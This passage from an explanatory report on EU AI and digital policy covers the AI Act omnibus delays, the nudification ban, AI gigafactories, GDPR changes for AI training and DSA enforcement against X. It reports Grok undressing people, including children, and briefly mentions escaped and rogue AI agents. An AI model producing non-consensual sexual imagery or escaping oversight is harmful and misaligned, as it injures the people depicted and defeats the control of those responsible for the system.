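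The delay can last much longer for a tool that is already on sale. If the company lawfully sells its first copy in November 2027, it can keep selling identical copies to new customers after December without meeting the high-risk requirements. It has to comply only once it significantly changes the design. A competitor that launches the same kind of tool in January 2028 must comply from the first sale. If the tool is intended for use by public authorities, such as a state employment agency, both provider and user must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

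The original Act already had such a grace period, but the postponement extends it to all tools companies launch in the additional 16 months. How much this matters depends on what counts as a significant change. Software companies update their products often, and a company that replaces a product's underlying model would probably lose the exemption for it. Still, the rule gives companies a reason not to improve old designs that need it.

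An AI system that stops lift doors from closing on a passenger is a safety component and falls under Annex I, so its compliance date moves by 12 months, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. In the meantime, the lift still has to pass ordinary lift safety checks. Only the requirements specific to AI, such as those on training data and logs, are delayed. The grace period may matter more for lifts than in hiring, because manufacturers can sell the same lift design for many years.

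An AI system that only decides which lift cabin to send to which floor, to shorten waiting times, is not a safety component under the amended definition unless its failure would endanger people. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) advises companies that this clarification may justify treating certain systems as not high-risk.

### The new ban

Parliament and the Council introduced the ban on "nudification" apps after a scandal over sexualised images made with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's xAI. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and covers realistic images, video and audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person engaged in sexual activity, without their explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

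A provider breaks the ban if it sells a system whose purpose is to make such material, or if it sells a general image generator that predictably produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent this and to correct misuse. The safeguards can include filters, training the model to refuse, and channels for reporting abuse. A user breaks the ban only by using a system to make such material, so someone who makes holiday pictures with a badly protected generator does not break the ban.

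The European Parliament and Council left cartoons out of the ban on intimate images and allowed exceptions for medical use. Enforcement will probably be hardest for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't switch off a copy on somebody else's computer. For this reason, the Regulation requires corrective measures to be judged in light of how the developer released the system.

### "Without lowering the bar on safety"

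When negotiators reached their deal on 7 May 2026, Virkkunen said, "we make it easier to innovate without lowering the bar on safety". She was right about the most capable models, because the amending law leaves their providers' duties on systemic risk unchanged and the Commission received its enforcement powers on time. The ban and the AI Office's new powers raise the level of protection.

For high-risk systems, the claim is true of most of the requirements but not of the protection people receive. The seller of a hiring tool will eventually have to do nearly everything the 2024 Act required, but applicants must wait 16 months longer for that protection, and some tools may never have to comply. A smaller loss is that a provider that considers its system harmless despite its sensitive purpose must still register it, but no longer has to summarise its reasons in the public database. National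 authorities can ask for the full assessment, but journalists and rejected applicants can't. This is hard to defend as simplification, because the provider still has to write the assessment.

Trade unionists object most to the treatment of machinery. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes. The emergency brake does not engage, and no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. The AI Act's high-risk rules would have required logs. The Commission now has until August 2028 to write equivalent requirements into the machinery law.

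The rules for lifts start automatically in August 2028, while those for forklifts depend on the Commission finishing further legislation. Its record with the high-risk guidelines gives the unions reason to worry. The Commission's defenders can answer that workers lose nothing if it delivers on time, since lifts and toys have the same date.

Before the package was published, three digital-rights groups wrote to Virkkunen that the changes "go far beyond mere simplification" and would deregulate core parts of the AI Act and of privacy law, Euronews (2025) reported. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, and the Greens in Parliament also saw the package as deregulation that would mainly benefit large technology companies. This criticism fits the privacy proposals better than the final AI law, because Parliament and the Council restored the registration duty and part of the literacy duty. But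 it does fit the delay, which benefits, among others, companies that sell AI for hiring, credit and education, while the people who bear the risk had no comparable lobby.

AI safety advocates have less to complain about in the text, because the amendments hardly touch the rules they care about most. They are more concerned that the Commission has set a precedent for moving the AI Act's deadlines under pressure, and that it has given the AI Office more companies to supervise when the office already struggles to verify what model developers tell it.

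*Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reported the opposite complaint from industry, that the Commission's simplification was too slow. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and says Brussels has only given itself more time. White & Case similarly told clients that the extension does not materially reduce the work required. These critics unintentionally support Virkkunen, because if companies still have almost the same work to do, the changes have not lowered the requirements by much.

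In November 2026, Michael McGrath, the commissioner for consumer protection, gave the Commission's general reply that simplification "does not mean deregulation" but less duplication and lower compliance costs (Duball, 2026, *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*). The single application for bodies that certify products under several laws fits that description, but the 16-month postponement does not, because it removes no duplication. Virkkunen gave the honest defence of the postponement in June 2025, when she said that companies need standards before they can sensibly comply.

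### More simplification from 2027

Virkkunen wants to go further. In her second progress report, published on 4 November 2026, she announces a "thorough regulatory deep cleaning" of EU digital legislation, according to the European Commission's *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen updates Council and Parliament on simplification, implementation and enforcement*. Digital law is one of twelve areas the Commission will examine as a priority in 2026 and 2027, according to its *Questions and Answers on the Communication*. The *Commission work programme 2027* (2026), from the same day, also promises more simplification in the digital field, although it opens with a list of threats that includes rogue AI agents hacking other systems.

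Virkkunen had promised Parliament a fitness check at her hearing. The Commission launched it in November 2025, with a consultation that ran until 11 March 2026, according to Linklaters' *EU Digital Omnibus*. The check is meant to show where the Commission should propose further changes in the second half of its term, as Lewis Silkin's *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025) noted.

A review of overlapping laws is sensible, and companies that must report one incident to several authorities have a fair grievance. But the timing is awkward for the AI Act. Companies should spend 2027 preparing for the December deadline, and a new round of simplification gives them a reason to wait in case the deadline moves again. Virkkunen could reduce that risk by ruling out a second postponement early, but after September 2025 companies may not believe her until the standards are published.

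## Computing power, data and pressure from Washington

Virkkunen argues that Europe must build and use AI as well as regulate it. In autumn 2025 she warned that Europe "still depends too much on non-European suppliers" and is too fragmented to scale up its innovations, according to Forum Europa's *Virkkunen Advocates Simplifying EU Regulations and Promoting "Technological Champions"*. She wanted European "champions" in AI and defence. Having European suppliers could also make AI easier to regulate, since a government whose hospitals and ministries run on one foreign company's model will hesitate to restrict that model.

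### Computing power

Virkkunen presented her main plan, the AI Continent Action Plan, in April 2025. Its most expensive part was computing power. AI Factories are public supercomputing centres that give start-ups and researchers computing time and technical help. AI gigafactories would be much larger data centres, with around 100,000 advanced chips each, where companies could train the most capable models. The Commission wanted up to five gigafactories and promised to mobilise €20 billion for them through InvestAI, a €200 billion investment programme.

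In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen on the Apply AI Strategy*, from 8 October 2025, she said the EU was building 13 AI Factories. She also cited over €230 billion of investment interest in the gigafactories as a sign of strong commitment, but these expressions of interest were not binding.

The Commission had planned to open the formal competition for gigafactories in late 2025. It opened the competition at the end of July 2026, now for seven sites that should operate by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). The deadline for bids has moved from 12 November to 3 December and then to 4 February 2027, as Sedlák reported in *Sliby vs. realita*. The public contribution has shrunk from €20 billion to €10 billion, which will come from EU funds and national budgets. The Commission expects private investors to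 add at least €20 billion. Jan Kavalírek, who works on a Czech bid, complained that another unexpected postponement didn't look very professional.

When EU leaders met in Dublin on 13 November for their first AI summit, the plan had "yet to fully take off". Stanciuc (2026) blamed this on a fight between member states over competitiveness spending in the EU's 2028–2034 budget, in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit*. The Sofia Globe's *EU to mobilise billions of euro for AI Gigafactories, Europe’s tech sovereignty* (2026) reported that von der Leyen said after the summit that about €30 billion was being mobilised for the seven sites. That equals the €10 billion of public and €20 billion of private money combined, but the Commission can't pick any winners before February. EUalive's *Europe’s digital future hangs on a budget* reported that the leaders failed again in late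 November to agree on the budget.

Most sites now look unlikely to be ready by mid-2028. After the bids arrive, the Commission and the winners will have less than 17 months to settle the funding, sign contracts, build the data centres and install the chips. A bidder that can extend an existing project, as the Czech one hopes to, might manage it. Virkkunen can't settle the budget dispute, but the Commission sets the bidding deadlines, so she shares responsibility for moving them. Even if they are ready on time, the gigafactories would be a modest start. Von der Leyen estimated in Dublin that tech sovereignty requires at least €500 billion, and the €30 billion for the gigafactories is 6% of that.

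The Cloud and AI Development Act, which Virkkunen promised at her hearing, is at an earlier stage. The Commission proposed it on 3 June 2026 to address a shortage of computing capacity and the EU's dependence on foreign cloud and AI providers, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). Members of Parliament were still working on it in November. Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that they want it to give Europe more control over essential technologies and help its industry grow.

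The most disputed part of the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act sets out four levels of assurance for cloud services and rules on how public bodies buy them. CCIA, an association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, called the proposal discriminatory in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (2026). By contrast, *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), by the legal scholar Kristina Irion and Zuzanna Warso, argues that the law would probably preserve the status quo, because it treats dependence on foreign providers as a problem of information security. A ministry can buy a very secure American service and remain just as dependent on it. If Irion and Warso are right, Virkkunen risks a trade dispute over a law that would do little for sovereignty.

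### Getting companies and scientists to use AI

On 8 October 2025 the Commission adopted two strategies, Apply AI for industry and public services and another for AI in science. Virkkunen noted that only 13.5% of European companies used AI. Under Apply AI, she asked companies and public bodies to consider AI first whenever they make strategic decisions, while weighing the risks. She also encouraged public bodies to "buy European AI". Apply AI came with about €1 billion, mostly from existing EU programmes, for projects such as AI-assisted medical screening centres and reusable software for public administrations. As part of the strategy, the Commission also announced competitions to develop European frontier models.

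Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, reported that the share of companies using AI had grown to 20% in 2025, but it collected most of those answers before the Apply AI strategy existed. Companies were already adopting AI quickly, so it will be hard to show that the strategy made a difference. A better measure would be whether the screening centres open and public bodies switch to European products.

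Virkkunen wants employers, hospitals and public offices to adopt AI quickly, but six weeks after her remarks, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules for many of the systems they would buy. Her remarks did not address this timing problem.

The science strategy introduced RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, which started as a pilot in November 2025. It pools money, computing power, data and researchers. One part supports basic research on AI, "in particular safe and secure frontier AI", and the other helps scientists in other fields use AI. Virkkunen linked it to von der Leyen's idea of a "CERN of AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva. The comparison overstates what RAISE is, since CERN has its own site, staff and machines, while RAISE mainly coordinates resources spread across Europe. Its value for AI safety will depend on how much of its computing power goes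 to safety research.

### Training on personal data

AI developers also need data. In its Data Union Strategy of 19 November 2025, the Commission promised to "unlock high-quality data for AI", for instance through a legal helpdesk and data labs that help companies find and prepare data. On the same day it proposed much more controversial changes to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, in an omnibus separate from the one on the AI Act.

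Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal ground to use personal data. Consent is one. Another is "legitimate interest", which a company can use without asking people first if it passes three tests:

- It must have a lawful and specific interest, such as building a chatbot.
- It must need the data for that purpose, so it can't use names and addresses if anonymous text would do.
- The rights and interests of the people concerned must not outweigh its own. What they could reasonably expect matters here, and children's interests count for more.

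Suppose a man describes a dispute with his landlord on a public forum under his own name. A developer that wants to train on the post must ask whether it needs his name and whether he could have expected a company to use the post this way. He can object, but under current law the developer can refuse if it shows compelling reasons.

The Commission proposed to state in the GDPR that developers can rely on legitimate interest to build and run AI. They would still have to weigh people's interests, use as little data as possible and give people an unconditional right to object. The Commission also wanted to let sensitive information, such as health data, stay in a training set in some cases if the developer had tried to keep it out.

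Developers often rely on legitimate interest already, but its use for AI training has been legally disputed, as KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains. The new article would settle much of that dispute in their favour.

Max Schrems, the founder of the privacy group noyb, called the package the biggest attack on Europeans' digital rights in years. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, objected most to a narrower definition of personal data, which it said would let companies "mark their own homework", according to The Brussels Times' *EU wants fewer cookies* (2025). If a company could decide that data was not personal because it couldn't identify anyone itself, the GDPR would not apply to its use of that data. McGrath, who presented the package with Virkkunen, replied that the amendments would make the GDPR clearer while preserving its "effectiveness and integrity". The stated aim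 of the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* (2025) is to reach the same objectives at a lower cost.

EDRi's objection to the definition was strong, and the governments evidently saw the problem. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026 and announced it in *Digital rulebook* (2026). It kept the existing definition, as White noted in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, but accepted the article on AI training. In *AI: EU Member States approve “digital expropriation” of Europeans for AI companies*, noyb condemned this as a massive loophole. Rudl (2026) judged in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the governments wanted to make most uses of data easier, often at the expense of privacy.

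"Expropriation" is too strong a word for a rule that keeps the three tests and largely confirms what developers already do. Still, the right to object protects people poorly here. The man on the forum can use it only if he knows a developer has copied his post. After training, the developer can't simply delete the post from the model. A duty to tell people before training, with a single place to object, would make the Commission's defence more convincing.

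None of this is law yet. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and can start negotiating with the Council only after that. Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Parliament's political camps were still far apart in October.

### Tech sovereignty and the United States

The European Parliament noted that the Commission's research centre defines digital sovereignty as the capacity to act independently in digital matters "while remaining open and connected to global networks". Virkkunen's measures fit this definition. She wants more European suppliers and a preference for them in public purchasing, but has not proposed shutting out American companies. To the Commission, sovereignty also means that the EU decides which rules apply in its own market.

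The US government objects mainly to those rules. In February 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and regulations burden American companies, and US officials have repeatedly called the DSA censorship. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. Later that month the State Department imposed visa bans on Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law, and on four campaigners against online hate and disinformation.

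Virkkunen said the fine had nothing to do with censorship. The case supports her, because it concerned misleading blue checkmarks, X's advertising records and researchers' access to data, not which posts X should remove. She has generally given Washington the same answer she gave at her hearing, that everyone who does business in Europe must follow its rules.

In September 2026, at a G20 ministerial meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, she made a more conciliatory argument. She told Axios that the European and US systems differ little in practice, because Europe regulates in advance while the US often gets similar protections through court cases. *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* (Stan, 2026) reports that she also pointed to hundreds of state laws. At the same meeting the US government launched the Carolina Principles, which urge governments not to create new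 AI rules or regulators.

Her comparison works fairly well for social media. In August, Meta settled with 51 attorneys general and agreed to block teenagers' overnight access to Instagram and Facebook and limit their use to two hours a day. The comparison works much less well for the dangers she had warned about all summer. Courts usually act after someone has suffered harm, and a lawsuit is of little use once a model has helped someone make a biological weapon. For the most capable models, testing before release is the main protection, so the "differences" she played down matter a great deal.

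That may be why Virkkunen pledged in autumn 2026 to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security. The EU can restrict a model on its own market but has much less power over what happens in American or Chinese laboratories. The Carolina Principles suggest that the US would reject anything involving a new regulator. A narrower agreement, such as one to share reports of escaped agents, might have a better chance. It would also help the AI Office, which has had to send OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests to learn more about their incidents.

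### Grok as a test of the DSA

The DSA is the best available test of whether American pressure changes what the Commission does, because the Commission has enforced it for longer than the AI Act's rules for models. Virkkunen was firm on elections early in her term. In January 2025, five weeks before the German election, the Commission demanded internal documents about X's recommender system, the software that chooses what users see. Elon Musk was then using X to support the far-right AfD. Virkkunen said every platform had to respect EU rules that keep the online environment fair, safe and democratic.

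The Grok case began a year later, around the turn of 2026, when the chatbot edited photographs to undress people, including children, at the request of X users. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of images of child sexual abuse at 23,000 or more, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. On 8 January the Commission ordered X to preserve its documents about Grok, and on 26 January it opened a formal investigation.

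The legal basis for the Grok investigation is Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA, which require the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services (Bellissens, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, 2026). The Commission is examining whether X did this for Grok, and whether it sent the Commission a separate risk report before adding Grok's functions to the platform, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission also extended an investigation from December 2023 into X's recommender system.

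Virkkunen called sexual deepfakes "a violent, unacceptable form of degradation". She said the investigation would determine whether X had treated the rights of Europeans, including women and children, as "collateral damage of its service", EUbusiness reported.

The evidence against X looks strong. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". X could argue that Grok is a separate service that did not belong in those reports. This is a real legal question because Grok comes in three variants, but Vergnolle concludes that each is either part of X's service or a related system that X had to assess.

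By 3 December 2026 the Commission had not decided the case. That is slow for the victims but not for the DSA:

| Case | Opened | Latest main step | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, checkmarks and transparency | December 2023 | €120 million fine, December 2025 | 24 months |
| Temu, illegal products | October 2024 | €200 million fine, first half of 2026 | At most 20 months |
| TikTok, harmful "rabbit holes" | February 2024 | Preliminary findings, November 2026 | 33 months |
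| Meta, scam advertisements | April 2024 | Preliminary findings, December 2026 | 31 months |
| X, Grok | January 2026 | No decision by 3 December 2026 | 10 months |

Preliminary findings are the European Commission's formal accusation. The company can inspect the file and reply before the Commission decides on a fine, which can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. Both the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* and its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) came long after the cases began. The Meta case also involves scammers' use of AI deepfakes to make public figures appear to recommend investments.

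A decision against X would leave much of the deepfake problem untouched. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. It linked 50 members to deepfake pornography, 46 of them women, which is about one in six of the female members. That count includes pages that merely place a link to an undressing app beside a politician's portrait. The researchers found manipulated images still online for eight members, all women. Most of the harm occurs on small sites, to which the DSA's strictest duties do not apply. The new AI Act ban covers the tools, but the EU has no fixed deadline for removing the images, whereas the US, through a federal law, and the UK now require removal within 48 hours.

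### Pressure or ordinary delay

There is some evidence that the US has influenced the timing of enforcement. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the Commission had put off its first decision on X during trade talks with Washington. The delay looks political, although the Commission still fined X five months later.

More recent events suggest that the Commission has not generally given in. On 31 August 2026 it designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the DSA, which gives OpenAI four months to meet the law's strictest duties, Stan reported. In September the US Justice Department applied to support X's court challenge to the fine, arguing that the Commission had exceeded its jurisdiction. A Commission spokesman replied that the Commission had "a lot of evidence" and would defend the decision (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The accusation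 against Meta followed in December. In July the Commission accepted changes that X had offered to remedy the breaches behind its fine, as Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reported.

Temu, a Chinese-owned marketplace, was fined more than X, but for a different breach, so the size of the fines doesn't show whether pressure from Washington affected enforcement. CCDH's *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (2026) explains that Temu had assessed its risks with general information about online shopping instead of examining its own service. X faces a similar accusation over Grok, which makes the Temu case a useful benchmark. If the Commission finds that X left Grok out of its assessments altogether, but closes the case in return for a few promises or imposes a much smaller fine relative to turnover than Temu's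 without explaining why, that would suggest pressure played a part.

Internal records would be stronger evidence. If they showed that officials had finished a draft decision and that Virkkunen, von der Leyen or the trade commissioner then held it back during negotiations with the US, ordinary delay would no longer be a plausible explanation. Requests for more documents, disputes over access to the file or new legal questions about Grok's three variants would instead suggest ordinary delay. Without such records, outsiders have to judge by how long the case takes. If the Commission has not decided by early 2028, the Grok case will have taken longer than its first case against X, even though the images involved are almost certainly illegal.
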